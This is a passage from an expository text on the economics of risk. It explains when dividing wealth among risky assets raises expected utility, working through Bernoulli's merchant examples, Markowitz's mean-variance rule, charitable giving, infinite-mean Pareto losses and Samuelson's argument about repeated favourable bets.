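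Sempronius can use this condition to decide whether to send some of his goods by a more dangerous route. Suppose a ship on the second route sinks with probability q, independently of the first. With logarithmic utility, a ducat adds three times as much utility when he has 4,000 ducats as when he has 12,000. If he moves one ducat's worth of goods to the second ship, he is a ducat richer if the first ship sinks and the second arrives, and a ducat poorer if the reverse happens. The move raises his expected utility if

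3 × 0.1 × (1 − q) > 1 × 0.9 × q,

which is true whenever q is less than 0.25. He should put something on the second ship even if that route is twice as dangerous as the first.

| Chance of sinking on the second route | Best share to send that way | Expected money from the goods | Value to Sempronius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 7,200 | 7,033 |
| 15% | 27% | 7,091 | 6,859 |
| 20% | 12% | 7,108 | 6,775 |
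| 25% | 0% | 7,200 | 6,751 |

In the third row, diversifying lowers his expected wealth by 92 ducats but still leaves him about 24 ducats better off than he would be with one ship.

For any independent second asset, the condition becomes

E[Y] > E[u′(X)X]/E[u′(X)].

The right-hand side is an average of X that weights each outcome by its probability times its marginal utility. Low outcomes get extra weight, so this average is below E[X] whenever the first asset is risky and utility is strictly concave. In Sempronius's case, the weighted average is 10,000 ducats, while expected wealth from the first ship is 11,200. Putting some wealth into an independent asset with an expected value between these two figures raises expected utility, even though the first asset has a higher expected value.

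The condition depends on the average of Y but not its variance. Even a very volatile independent asset is worth holding in a small enough amount, because the risk it adds grows with the square of its share, though its volatility does affect how much to hold. Merton (1977), in *On the Microeconomic Theory of Investment under Uncertainty*, therefore distinguished the risk of holding a security alone from the risk it adds to a portfolio. By the second measure, a security that is independent of the rest of a well-chosen portfolio is no riskier than a safe asset, however risky it would be alone.

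Dividing wealth doesn't help when the second asset copies the first and adds noise. If Y = X + e, where e averages zero for every outcome of X, then E[u′(X)e] is zero and the best share to put in Y is zero. Y tends to do badly whenever X does, so it offers no protection when money is scarce. Merton proved more generally that every risk-averse investor should avoid a security that pays the same as some other available portfolio plus noise unrelated to the other securities.

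### Assets that pay when the others fail

An asset is more useful still if it tends to pay well when the first pays badly. The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together. It is the average of the product of their distances from their own averages, and it is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Hildreth and Tesfatsion (1977), in *A Note on Dependence between a Venture and a Current Prospect*, used it to split the condition for adding a venture into two parts. For a move from the first asset to the second, these are

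E[u′(X)(Y − X)] = E[u′(X)] × (E[Y] − E[X]) + Cov(u′(X), Y − X).

The first part depends on which asset pays more on average. The second part is positive if the second asset tends to beat the first when marginal utility is high, which is when the first asset has done badly.

Suppose that storms never hit both of Sempronius's routes together, so at most one ship sinks. If each sinks with probability 0.1, dividing the goods equally makes them worth 7,065 ducats, compared with 7,033 when the risks are independent. He should also accept a riskier second route than he would if the risks were independent, sending some goods by it as long as the chance of sinking there is below 30 per cent. Brumelle (1974), in *When Does Diversification between Two Investments Pay?*, recalls Samuelson's example of buying shares in both a coal company and an ice company. Presumably a cold year helps the first and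 a hot year the second.

Insurance is an extreme case, since it pays only when something else goes wrong. Hildreth and Tesfatsion treat a policy as a venture that may be worth buying even if it loses money on average, because of its covariance with marginal utility. They let the buyer insure any share of the loss at a proportionate price, an option Bernoulli did not give Caius. If full cover for his cargo costs 800 rubles, Caius should buy some insurance when his other wealth is below about 15,333 rubles. When he had to insure everything or nothing, the threshold was 5,043 rubles. With exactly that much other wealth, he should now insure about 42 per cent of the cargo. He should never insure all of it at this price. Hildreth and Tesfatsion show that full cover is best only if the premium is no higher than the expected loss, assuming that the buyer's other wealth is independent of the loss.

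A negative correlation between the two payouts (their covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) isn't always enough for dividing wealth between them to raise expected utility. A venture might pay well in mildly bad years but fail in the worst ones, when a cautious person needs money most. One of Hildreth and Tesfatsion's sufficient conditions rules this out by requiring the venture's expected payout to fall steadily as the current prospect's payout rises.

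### How Markowitz's argument differs

Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952) made the case for diversification that is now standard in finance, without starting from utility. He took it as obvious that diversification is sensible, so he rejected the rule of maximising expected return, which never ranks a diversified portfolio above every undiversified one. He proposed instead that investors treat a high expected return as good and a high variance as bad, and choose among "efficient" portfolios, those with the lowest variance for their expected return and the highest expected return for their variance.

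The variance of a portfolio with a share s in the second asset is

(1 − s)²Var(X) + s²Var(Y) + 2s(1 − s)Cov(X, Y).

Because of the last term, the choice of assets matters as well as their number. Markowitz remarked that a portfolio of sixty different railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry are more likely to do badly at the same time.

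If assets X and Y have the same average, an investor who holds only X lowers the variance by moving a little money into Y when Cov(X, Y) is less than Var(X). The expected-utility condition reduces to this if utility is quadratic, because marginal utility is then a straight line, but with other utility functions the two can disagree. Suppose one portfolio leaves an investor with 110 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, and another leaves her with 65 or 135 with equal probability. Both average 100. The first has a variance of 900 and the second 1,225, so the first is better by Markowitz's rule. But if she has logarithmic utility, the first is worth the same to her as a certain 86.5 or so, and the second about 93.7. Variance gives equal weight to equal distances above and below the average, while a person with logarithmic utility cares a great deal about the small chance of being left with 10.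 Someone with no use for wealth above 110 would agree with Markowitz's rule here, so neither portfolio is riskier in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that ranking by variance always agrees with expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic.

Markowitz accepts expected utility as the right standard and defends his rule as an approximation to it. In *Topics in Applied Investment Management* (2012), he reports tests that he and Levy published in 1979. For logarithmic utility, expected utility and an approximation based on mean and variance had a correlation of 0.997 across the annual returns of 149 investment companies. The correlation was 0.880 across 97 individual stocks, but rose to 0.998 for portfolios of five or six of those stocks. For one extremely cautious utility function, the correlation for the investment companies was only 0.447. Markowitz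 thinks this function matters little, because someone who had it would prefer a sure return of 10 per cent to an even chance of a zero return or a return of a billion per cent. He also cites work by Grauer showing that the approximation can fail for portfolios bought largely with borrowed money.

Derivations of Markowitz's portfolios from expected utility have usually assumed quadratic utility, returns with a symmetrical distribution such as the normal, or risky assets that barely outperform safe ones. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, derives the portfolios as an approximation without any of these assumptions. To test how much the approximation leaves out, Whelan added a term for lopsided returns. With American data from 1926 to 2026, this raised the share of stocks in a mixture of stocks and government bonds from 40.2 per cent to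 at most 41.6 per cent.

These results concern fairly moderate risks. Sempronius faces a much larger risk with one ship, and, as with Caius's cargo, an approximation from the mean and variance is much too low. It gives a risk premium of 254 ducats, when the true figure is 449. With ten ships, it gives 26 ducats, close to the true figure of 27. The approximation therefore greatly understates the benefit of diversifying.

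## When dividing wealth among risks does not help

Sempronius gains from a second ship because his utility is concave, the ships do not sink together, the extra ship costs him nothing and his average loss is finite. If one of these conditions fails, dividing his goods may leave him no better off, or even worse off.

### When only a threshold matters

Bernoulli's prisoner owns 2,000 ducats and needs 4,000 to buy his freedom. Suppose that nothing else matters to him, so his utility is 1 if he reaches 4,000 ducats and 0 if he doesn't. He can bet any amount at even money on the toss of a fair coin. If he stakes all 2,000 ducats on one toss, he goes free with probability ½. If he divides the money equally between two tosses, he has to win both, and his chance falls to ¼. With four tosses of 500 ducats each, it falls to 1/16. His expected wealth is 2,000 ducats in every case.

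No other plan of fair bets gives him a better chance of reaching 4,000 ducats than the single toss. Fair bets leave his expected wealth at 2,000 ducats. If he reaches 4,000 with probability p, his expected wealth is at least 4,000p, so p cannot exceed ½. Keeping the money gives him no chance, so he should accept even a toss that he wins only 40 per cent of the time.

Sempronius would be in a similar position if his creditors were going to ruin him unless all his goods arrived. He would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping ruin with one ship, but only an 81 per cent chance with two. The table shows how these chances change if he needs to land only part of the cargo.

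| Ships | Chance of landing at least half | Chance of landing at least three-quarters | Chance of landing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 95% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 93% | 35% |

With a very large number of ships, the share of the cargo that arrives will almost certainly be close to the average of nine-tenths. The owner is then nearly sure to meet any requirement below that share and nearly sure to miss any above it. With only a few ships, the result also depends on which shares of the cargo can arrive. If he splits it equally between two ships, for instance, he can land at least three-quarters only if both arrive.

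Most people care about a threshold and also about how much money they have on either side of it. Suppose Sempronius has logarithmic utility, but any loss at sea also damages his reputation, and using a second ship makes such a loss more likely. He should still use the second ship if the damage to his reputation is less bad than losing a quarter of his remaining wealth, but not if it is worse. If it is equally bad, the two options are equally good.

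Dividing helps when one success is enough to reach a threshold. In an essay on charitable giving, Tomasik (2013) imagines two people who plan to donate what they earn from working at start-up companies. Each company has a 3 per cent chance of success, in which case each of the two who works there earns $10 million. Money beyond the first $10 million does much less good. The chance that they will have at least $10 million to give is 3 per cent if they work at the same company and 5.9 per cent if they work at separate companies whose fortunes are independent.

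### Convex utility

When utility is convex over all the outcomes a person might face, Jensen's inequality is reversed and becomes an argument against equal shares. Suppose a person's utility is the square of her wealth, and she can choose between two independent gambles or split her wealth between them. Either gamble, if she puts everything into it, has an even chance of leaving her with 200 ducats or nothing. Putting everything into one gamble is as good for her as having about 141 ducats for certain, while putting half into each is only as good as having about 122.

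Chen, Hu and colleagues prove in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2025) that Dekel's link between risk aversion and diversification holds even when the risks are independent and identically distributed, with finite averages. To see why a preference for diversification requires concave utility, suppose someone can divide her money between two independent coin tosses that each pay a or b. If she holds half of each, the tosses differ half the time and she gets the midpoint of a and b. Otherwise they match, and she has an even chance of a or b, as she would with one toss. Dividing therefore helps only if the utility of the midpoint is at least the average of the utilities of a and b. If that is true for every a and b, her utility curve is concave.

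Someone with Friedman and Savage's partly convex utility should therefore divide her savings if all the likely results are on the concave part of the curve. But suppose she buys a lottery ticket because a very large prize would carry her up through the convex part, and nine friends with similar tickets suggest sharing any winnings. She may do better to refuse, even though sharing would give her about ten times the chance of winning a tenth of the prize.

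### Small gifts to large causes

If utility is linear in wealth, spreading risk neither helps nor hurts in itself. Any division between two options with the same average return is equally good, but if one has a higher average return, putting all the wealth in it is best.

Few people have linear utility over their own wealth, but linear utility can be a good approximation for a small donor to a large cause. Suppose the donor wants to do as much good as possible, so we can measure her utility by the amount of good done. A charity's first dollars usually do more good than its later ones, but a small gift changes the charity's total funding so little that each dollar of the gift does about the same amount of good.

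Suppose two charities each have a budget of $1 million, and the good each does grows with the logarithm of its budget. An extra dollar currently does 10 per cent more good at the first charity than at the second. A donor with $1,000 should give it all to the first, because the gift lowers the value of a further dollar there by only 0.1 per cent. She should start giving to the second charity only after giving $100,000 to the first. A donor with $1 million should give about $571,000 to the first and $429,000 to the second.

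The small donor may be unsure which charity is better, but once she has accounted for that uncertainty in estimating how much good a dollar does at each one, it gives her no further reason to split the gift. Giving to both makes her more likely to do some good but lowers the good she does on average. Tomasik concludes that donors to large charities should give everything to the one with the highest expected value. He thinks people who divide their gifts are often trying to make sure they have some impact, even though sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one.

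The same reasoning seems to support taking risks in earning and investing the money. If twice as much money does twice as much good, a donor should accept any gamble that raises her expected donations, including risky careers and investments that other people avoid. Tomasik does not think value is quite linear for very large sums, and guesses that he could do at most 300 to 500 times as much good with $1 billion as with $1 million. If the good done were a power of the sum given, those figures would imply relative risk aversion of 0.10 to 0.17, which is close to linear utility (0) and far from logarithmic utility (1). The estimate rests on one person's guess about his own giving.

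### Why donors may still divide their gifts or avoid risk

Small charities are different because the first gift to a new one may determine whether it starts, and its first employees may be much better than the next ones it could hire. A large donor can quickly use up the best opportunities at one such charity, so she has reason to fund several. If a new charity depends on only a few donors, Tomasik thinks they should also be cautious with their own wealth, because the charity needs reliable funding. A rich donor might escape diminishing returns by funding hundreds of new charities, but he doubts that she could find that many good ones.

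Investment risk raises a further problem even for large charities, because donors tend to lose money at the same time. Tomasik reports that donations to Yale fell by 28 per cent in 2008–2009, while the stock market fell by 38 per cent. In his example, a charity does one unit of good with each dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units with each dollar after that. It has $110 million in a good year and $90 million in a bad year. A small donor cannot change how much good an extra dollar does, but that dollar does one unit of good in the bad year and 0.9 units in the good year.

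Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and she is considering an investment that gains G dollars in a good year and loses L in a bad one. It increases the good she does on average only if 0.9G is greater than L, so the gain must be at least 11 per cent larger than the loss. If the investment's results were unrelated to the charity's income, any gain larger than the loss would be enough. This is the covariance condition from the choice between two assets, with the charity's total funding in place of the investor's own wealth.

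So being a small donor is not enough to justify unusual financial risks. If all the donors to a cause decide that they are too small to matter and buy only shares, the cause depends entirely on the stock market. How much risk donors should take together depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as the cause's total funding rises, including funding from governments and other donors. An individual donor can consider whether the others are taking too much or too little risk and invest to correct the balance. If the others have put too much into shares, even a small donor should hold safe assets.

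The disagreement about how much risk donors should take is therefore largely about the shape of that curve. Tomasik expects a charity's marginal value to fall much more slowly than an individual's marginal utility, so he still thinks donors should be much less risk-averse than most investors. This is plausible for a donor who can switch to another cause when the first has enough money, but less so for one who cares only about a narrow cause with few good uses for more money.

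The information gained from dividing gifts can also be a good reason to do it, even if utility is exactly linear. Suppose a donor will give $10,000 this year and $100,000 next year. An established charity does 10 units of good per $1,000. A new one does 20 units with probability one-third and 4 units otherwise, an average of about 9.3. If a $1,000 gift is enough to show how effective the new charity is, giving it that amount does about 0.7 fewer units of good on average this year. But it also gives her a one-third chance of doing 2,000 units of good next year instead of 1,000, an average gain of about 333. The argument doesn't work if she will never learn the result, or if someone else would pay for the test anyway.

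### Risks that strike together

If two ships always sink or arrive together, Sempronius gains nothing by using both. Whatever share he puts on each, he receives all his goods or none, with the same probabilities as if he had used one ship. Dividing his goods can help only if one ship might sink while the other arrives.

If two ships each sink with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly one sinks is 0.18 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the losses. The owner's gain in expected utility from dividing the goods equally between the ships is proportional to 1 − r. Divided this way, the goods are worth 7,033 ducats to him when r is 0, 6,892 when it is 0.5 and 6,779 when it is 0.9. When r is 1, they are worth 6,751, the same as with one ship.

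Adding more ships can't remove a risk that they all share. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a storm that sinks the whole fleet. Otherwise, each ship sinks independently, with a probability that brings its total risk to 10 per cent. However many ships Sempronius uses, the value of his goods can't rise above about 6,980 ducats, compared with 7,200 if all the risks were independent.

### When another ship costs too much

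Suppose Sempronius must pay a fixed fee for each ship after the first, out of the money he has at home. The table shows what the goods are worth to him after he pays the fees.

| Ships | No fee | Fee of 100 ducats | Fee of 300 ducats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,751 | 6,751 | 6,751 |
| 2 | 7,033 | 6,931 | 6,727 |
| 3 | 7,099 | 6,897 | 6,492 |

At a fee of 100 ducats per extra ship, he should use a second ship but not a third, which would reduce his risk premium by only another 66 ducats. At a fee of 300, he should load everything on one ship. The break-even fee for the second ship is about 276 ducats, slightly less than the 282 ducats by which that ship reduces his risk premium, because he must pay the fee even when he has lost his goods and needs the money most.

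Fixed costs matter more for small sums. If Sempronius had only 800 ducats' worth of goods at sea, a tenth as much, a second ship would be worth about 3.5 ducats to him. The benefit is roughly proportional to the square of the amount at risk, so even a trivial fee or a little extra work can outweigh it.

### Losses with an infinite average

Samuelson's proof that equal shares are best applies only to risks with a finite average, and he noted that dividing might make matters worse without one. The standard examples are Pareto losses. In the simplest version, the loss is always at least 1, and for any higher level x, the chance that it exceeds x is

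1/x^α.

The smaller α is, the more likely very large losses are. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. When α is exactly 1, a loss exceeds 10 with probability 1/10 and 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. Losses between 1 and 2 then contribute about 0.69 to the average, and so do losses between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on without end, much as in the St. Petersburg game.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that dividing such losses makes large losses more likely. Suppose several people each face an independent Pareto loss with the same α, no greater than 1. If one of them exchanges her own loss for a share of each person's loss, and her shares add up to 1, she becomes more likely to lose more than any given amount above the minimum. One quantity has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is at least as likely to exceed any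 given level, so the dominant loss is the worse one.

When α is 1, the chance that half of each of two losses adds up to more than x is

1/x + log(2x − 1)/(2x²),

where the logarithm is the natural one. The first term is the chance that a single loss exceeds x, and the second is the penalty for dividing.

| Level | Chance that one whole loss exceeds it | Chance that half of each of two losses exceeds it |
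|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1004% |

The proof is short for two losses and equal shares. If either loss reaches 19, the average is at least 10, because the other loss is at least 1. Each loss reaches 19 with probability 1/19, so at least one does with probability 1 − (18/19)², or about 10.2 per cent. A single loss reaches 10 with a probability of only 10 per cent. More generally, the average is at least x if either loss reaches 2x − 1, and the probability of that is greater than 1/x whenever x is greater than 1. Chen and colleagues extend the result to unequal shares, more losses and smaller values of α.

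Dividing losses reduces what each person loses in any one disaster but exposes her to more disasters. With n equal shares, a single disaster must be about n times as large to push her total loss above a very high level x. The chance that any one disaster is that large falls by a factor of n^α, but n disasters could now do it. The chance of exceeding x is therefore multiplied by about n^(1 − α). Dividing losses ten ways cuts this chance to about a tenth if α is 2, but more than doubles it if α is 0.65.

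This cannot happen with identically distributed losses that have a finite average, unless the losses are always equal to each other. Dividing wealth among them leaves the average loss unchanged, but a loss more likely to exceed every level would have a higher average.

The theorem does not show that an ordinary risk-averse person should refuse to share Pareto losses. As Chen and colleagues point out, her expected utility is minus infinity either way, so it can't rank the two options. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest an "overtaking criterion" for such cases. It compares the best 1 per cent of outcomes under one option with the best 1 per cent under the other, does the same for every other percentile and adds up the differences in utility. A single loss is better by this test, but the test is an addition to expected utility theory.

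Expected utility does give an answer for someone who can lose only a limited amount. Suppose the owners of an insurance company have put in capital of 10 and can't lose more than that. With α equal to 1, they lose 3.30 on average if the company insures one whole loss and 3.80 if it insures half of each of two, so they should prefer to insure the one whole loss.

### The same amounts as profits

If the Pareto amounts are profits, the same theorem shows that dividing is better. Half of each of two investments is more likely than one whole investment to bring in more than any given amount above the minimum. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility and no other wealth can invest in projects with α equal to 1. One whole project is worth as much to her as receiving 2.72 for certain, and half of each of two is worth as much as receiving 3.30 for certain.

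She does not need to be risk-averse to prefer the divided investment. Chen and colleagues (2025) show that a more even division is at least as good for anyone whose utility rises with money, even if her utility function is convex. They suggest this as a reason why venture capital firms invest in many start-ups, since some estimates put α below 1 for returns on technological innovations. This is possible, but such firms may also diversify because their investors are risk-averse or because they learn from each investment.

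The St. Petersburg game behaves in almost the same way. Chen and colleagues show that half of each of two games is at least as likely as one whole game to pay any given amount or more. Two people who each hold a turn at the game could therefore swap halves without either having reason to object. But the result fails for three games. When the prizes start at two coins, one game has a 75 per cent chance of paying less than eight coins, while a third of each of three games has about a 76 per cent chance.

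### What remains when losses have a limit

No real loss is infinite, because only a finite amount can be destroyed. Suppose each Pareto loss with α equal to 1 is capped at 1,000. The average loss is then about 7.9, whether or not people divide the losses. Samuelson's theorem applies again, so a risk-averse person who has to bear her whole loss should take equal shares.

Even so, half of each of two losses is still more likely than one whole loss to exceed any given level from 1 up to about 500. Above that, one disaster is no longer enough to push the two halves together over the level, so the whole loss is more likely to exceed it. For example, a single whole loss exceeds 900 with probability 1 in 900, but the two halves together exceed it with probability less than 1 in 600,000.

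The limit therefore makes no difference to the insurance company's owners, who still lose 3.30 on average with one whole loss and 3.80 with two halves. It does affect whoever must pay the rest, which averages 4.6 with one whole loss and 4.1 with two halves. The owners prefer the single loss because their utility is flat once they have lost their capital, so it isn't concave over the whole range of losses. With limited losses, the case against dividing depends on a threshold, as it did for the prisoner.

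Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, likewise report that a preference for undivided losses can persist under a high enough limit. The estimates of α they collect for real losses are between 0.6 and 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquakes. One study of banks' losses from fraud, errors and similar failures found values below 1 in six of eight business lines, but only two were significantly below 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no one can be sure a real dataset comes from a distribution with an infinite average. The estimate depends most on the largest losses, and any dataset contains few of them.

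If people did face such losses, they would have little reason to pool them. In the market that Chen and colleagues model, people may exchange whole losses but never share them. They can still gain by passing losses to outsiders who are more willing to bear risk, as Caius did when he bought insurance.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The original theorem compares a single Pareto loss with a divided one. Chen and colleagues (2025) show that each step towards equal shares makes large losses more likely, so a 60–40 split is worse than an 80–20 split, and three equal shares are worse than two. The result also holds for losses that occur only when a rare event happens, such as an earthquake, and for losses with one kind of positive dependence.

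When the losses have different distributions, it is less clear which single loss to compare with the divided portfolio. Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, compares the portfolio with one whole loss picked at random, where the chance of picking each loss equals its share in the portfolio. He proves that the portfolio is more likely to exceed any given size of loss if the losses are independent and scaling one down reduces its chance of exceeding that size no more than proportionally. For example, halving a loss must leave it at least half as likely as before to exceed that size. Pareto losses with α of 1 or less meet this condition, even if their values of α differ.

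Vincent also shows that dividing independent losses always raises the chance of exceeding low enough levels, even when their averages are finite. For example, using a second ship makes it more likely that Sempronius loses something. For most risks, dividing makes losses above some level less likely, but for the losses in Vincent's theorem, it raises the chance of exceeding every level.

Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, study losses that accumulate over time. They find conditions under which dividing them raises the chance of exceeding every level, however long the period. Under these conditions, dividing can also make an insurer more likely to be ruined by a given date. In one of their other examples, dividing raises the chance of exceeding every level over all sufficiently long periods, but not over a short one. They also show that the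 probabilities of the very largest losses don't determine whether dividing is harmful at every level, because two distributions can have the same probabilities for those losses but different ones for smaller losses.

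## Why a hundred favourable bets are not simply safer than one

Sempronius gained from a second ship because he divided a fixed cargo between the two. If he had bought a second cargo and sent that to sea as well, he would have had twice as much to lose. Taking the same bet many times adds risks instead of dividing them. This can make a cautious person worse off even when every bet is favourable and the chance of losing money overall becomes tiny.

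In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet on one coin toss. They could choose the side, and would win $200 if they were right and lose $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets, since he would then be "virtually sure to come out ahead". Samuelson thought this answer was a mistake for anyone who judges bets by expected utility, as the colleague said he did.

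### The total and the average

The hundred bets look attractive because they gain $5,000 on average, and the colleague loses money only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. The worst result, a loss of $10,000, has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

The law of large numbers concerns the average result per toss. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is $150 for one toss and $150/√n for the average of n independent tosses, so it falls to $15 for a hundred. But the colleague receives the total, whose standard deviation is $150 × √n, or $1,500 for a hundred tosses. One toss always ends $150 away from its expected gain of $50. A hundred tosses end that close to their expected gain of $5,000 only if he wins exactly 50, which happens about 8 per cent of the time.

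As the number of bets, n, increases, the chance of an overall loss shrinks, because the expected gain grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n. But the possible losses get larger, and expected utility depends on their size as well as their probability.

People seem to understand that the total varies more as a gamble is repeated. In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, Klos, Weber and Weber (2005) asked business students to value simple gambles played once, five times or fifty times. The students correctly expected the standard deviation of the total to rise with the number of plays, but they still shared the colleague's preferences. Their judgments of risk had little to do with the standard deviation and more to do with the chance of a loss. They overestimated that chance, so their attraction to repeated gambles did not come from underestimating it.

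### Choosing by the chance of coming out ahead

The colleague's remark suggests a different rule, choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Lopes (1996), in *When time is of the essence*, thinks that people choose between gambles in roughly this way, and defends rules based on probability for people aiming at a particular level of wealth. Expected utility theory leads to similar choices when only reaching a threshold matters, as with Bernoulli's prisoner.

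Choosing whichever option will probably leave you ahead works badly as a general rule. Samuelson pointed out that anyone following it would prefer a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars to doing nothing, even with a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. They would also accept two tosses of his coin, which come out ahead three times in four, although his colleague refused two. And they would pay any price per turn to play the St. Petersburg game, given enough turns. At Nicolas Bernoulli's price of twenty coins, it takes about a trillion turns before the player is likely to be ahead.

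The rule can also produce circular preferences. Let X be a 51 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 49 per cent chance of losing $100, and let Z be an independent gamble with a 51 per cent chance of losing $1 and a 49 per cent chance of winning $100. A person following the rule prefers X to doing nothing, and doing nothing to Z. But Z turns out better than X unless X yields a $1 gain and Z a $1 loss. Z is therefore better 74 per cent of the time, so the person also prefers Z to X.

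### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson proved that a person who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth within some range should also refuse any series of independent bets of the same kind that cannot take her wealth outside that range.

The proof works back from the last bet. Let W₀ be her present wealth, W₉₉ her wealth after 99 bets and X the result of one more. For every possible value w of W₉₉, she would refuse a single bet, so

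E[u(w + X)] < u(w).

The last toss is independent of the others, so this holds however they turned out. Averaging over all the possible values of w gives

E[u(W₁₀₀)] < E[u(W₉₉)].

A hundred bets are therefore worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none.

In his informal version, Samuelson started from the first bet and said that someone who refuses one toss can't accept two. The philosopher Lara Buchak objects that a person who knows more bets are coming might accept the first because of them. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, avoids the objection by starting from the last bet, when no more are coming.

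The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the first 99 bets could produce, from $9,900 below her present wealth to $19,800 above it, and not only at her present wealth. Samuelson warned in a footnote that people who would accept the bet when richer might rationally accept a long series of such bets, provided the penalty for losses is not infinite.

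### Who meets the condition

A person with constant absolute risk aversion who refuses the bet once meets the condition automatically. With the utility function −e^(−cx), winning $200 multiplies her utility by e^(−200c) and losing $100 multiplies it by e^(100c). One bet therefore multiplies her expected utility by

m = ½e^(−200c) + ½e^(100c).

Her utility is negative, so multiplying it by m lowers it if m is greater than 1. She should then refuse the bet, which happens when c exceeds about 0.0048 per dollar. A hundred bets multiply her expected utility by m¹⁰⁰, which is greater than 1 whenever m is. If c is 0.005, one bet is as bad for her as losing $1.65, and a hundred are as bad as losing $165. If c is 0.004, one bet is worth $7.47 to her, and a hundred are worth $747.

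The chance that a hundred bets lose $4,000 or more in total is about 1 in 1.8 billion. But for the first of these two people, whose c is 0.005, those losses lower expected utility so much that she should refuse the package even if every other result made her infinitely rich.

Logarithmic utility is quite different. A person with wealth w should accept the single bet if

(w + 200)(w − 100) > w²,

which is true whenever she has more than $200. Samuelson's theorem has nothing to tell a person who accepts the single bet, and she won't necessarily want more of them. With $240, she should take one bet but refuse two.

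A person can also refuse one bet and accept two. Suppose her utility curve has a kink at her present wealth, so that each dollar below it counts 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. One bet changes her expected utility by ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so she refuses. Two bets change it by ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, so she accepts. A hundred bets are worth almost their full expected gain of $5,000 to her. She does not meet Samuelson's condition because she would refuse a single bet only while her wealth is within about $33 of the kink, and the first toss always moves her further away than that.

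This person maximises expected utility and fits the colleague's description of himself. But she explains the colleague's choices only if his utility curve happens to bend sharply at exactly the wealth he had at lunch. If the bend moves whenever his wealth changes, his utility depends on gains and losses, not on total wealth alone.

### When a long enough series becomes acceptable

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, found a class of utility functions for which a person should accept a long enough series of favourable bets, even if she would refuse each one alone. The bets must be independent, and their average gains must not shrink towards zero. The main requirement is that utility must not fall too fast as losses grow.

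*When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002) gives a condition that we can apply to Samuelson's bet. Suppose that a person would benefit from at least some gain in wealth, and that losing y dollars never lowers her utility by more than B × e^(cy), where B is a fixed number and c is less than 0.0048. The results in which n bets lose money overall then lower her expected utility by at most B × mⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows because m is now less than 1. Meanwhile she becomes almost certain to gain, so a long enough series must raise her expected utility.

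As the series gets longer, large total losses become less likely but more harmful. If their probability falls faster than their harm grows, the series eventually becomes acceptable. The person with the kink meets this condition easily, because the harm she suffers from a loss grows only in proportion to its size. Someone with exponential utility and c above 0.0048 does not meet it, and rejects the series however long it is.

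The result assumes that a person can go arbitrarily far into debt, since n bets could cost her 100n dollars. It therefore doesn't cover logarithmic utility.

Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers only packages that a person could pay for if she lost every bet. He assumes that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, the more secure of Arrow's two hypotheses. If each bet has average gain μ and variance σ², and the bets are small, she should accept N of them only if

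−u″/u′ < 2μ/(σ² + Nμ²).

The right-hand side gets smaller as N rises, so she must be richer to accept more bets. Her expected gain grows in proportion to N, but the average squared change in her wealth, which matters because her utility is concave, grows faster.

For larger bets, Whelan calculated expected utilities exactly. The table gives the lowest wealth, in whole dollars, at which a person with constant relative risk aversion should accept various numbers of Samuelson's bets.

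| Number of bets | Relative risk aversion 1.5 | Relative risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $299 | $401 |
| 2 | $338 | $435 |
| 3 | $386 | $475 |
| 5 | $520 | $580 |
| 8 | $801 | $815 |

A person with relative risk aversion of 2 and $450 should therefore take one or two bets, but not three. Much richer people prefer larger packages of bets to smaller ones, but they would also accept a single bet, so they don't share the colleague's preferences.

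Someone with constant relative risk aversion who refuses one bet must also refuse a package of many such bets, as long as the package can't exhaust her wealth. Take the utility function −1/x, which has relative risk aversion of 2. The integral of e^(−cx) over all positive values of c is 1/x, so −1/x is a mixture of the exponential utility functions −e^(−cx). For each of these, if one bet multiplies expected utility by m, then N independent bets multiply it by m^N, and m^N − 1 is never less than N(m − 1). Because these utilities are negative, N bets change expected utility by at most N times the change from one. This holds for every function in the mixture, so it also holds for −1/x. If one bet lowers her expected utility, N bets lower it at least N times as much. The same argument covers the other utility functions in this family, including the logarithm, because they are mixtures with different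 weights, apart from constants that don't affect choices.

This argument needs only her refusal at her present wealth, so it covers people whom Samuelson's theorem does not. Whelan estimates that someone with $10,001 would refuse a hundred bets only if her relative risk aversion were above 8.5, and would refuse a single bet only if it were above 48. He concludes that the colleague was either joking or not maximising expected utility. (Prices have risen about tenfold since the early 1960s, so the bet was more like one of $2,000 against $1,000 today.)

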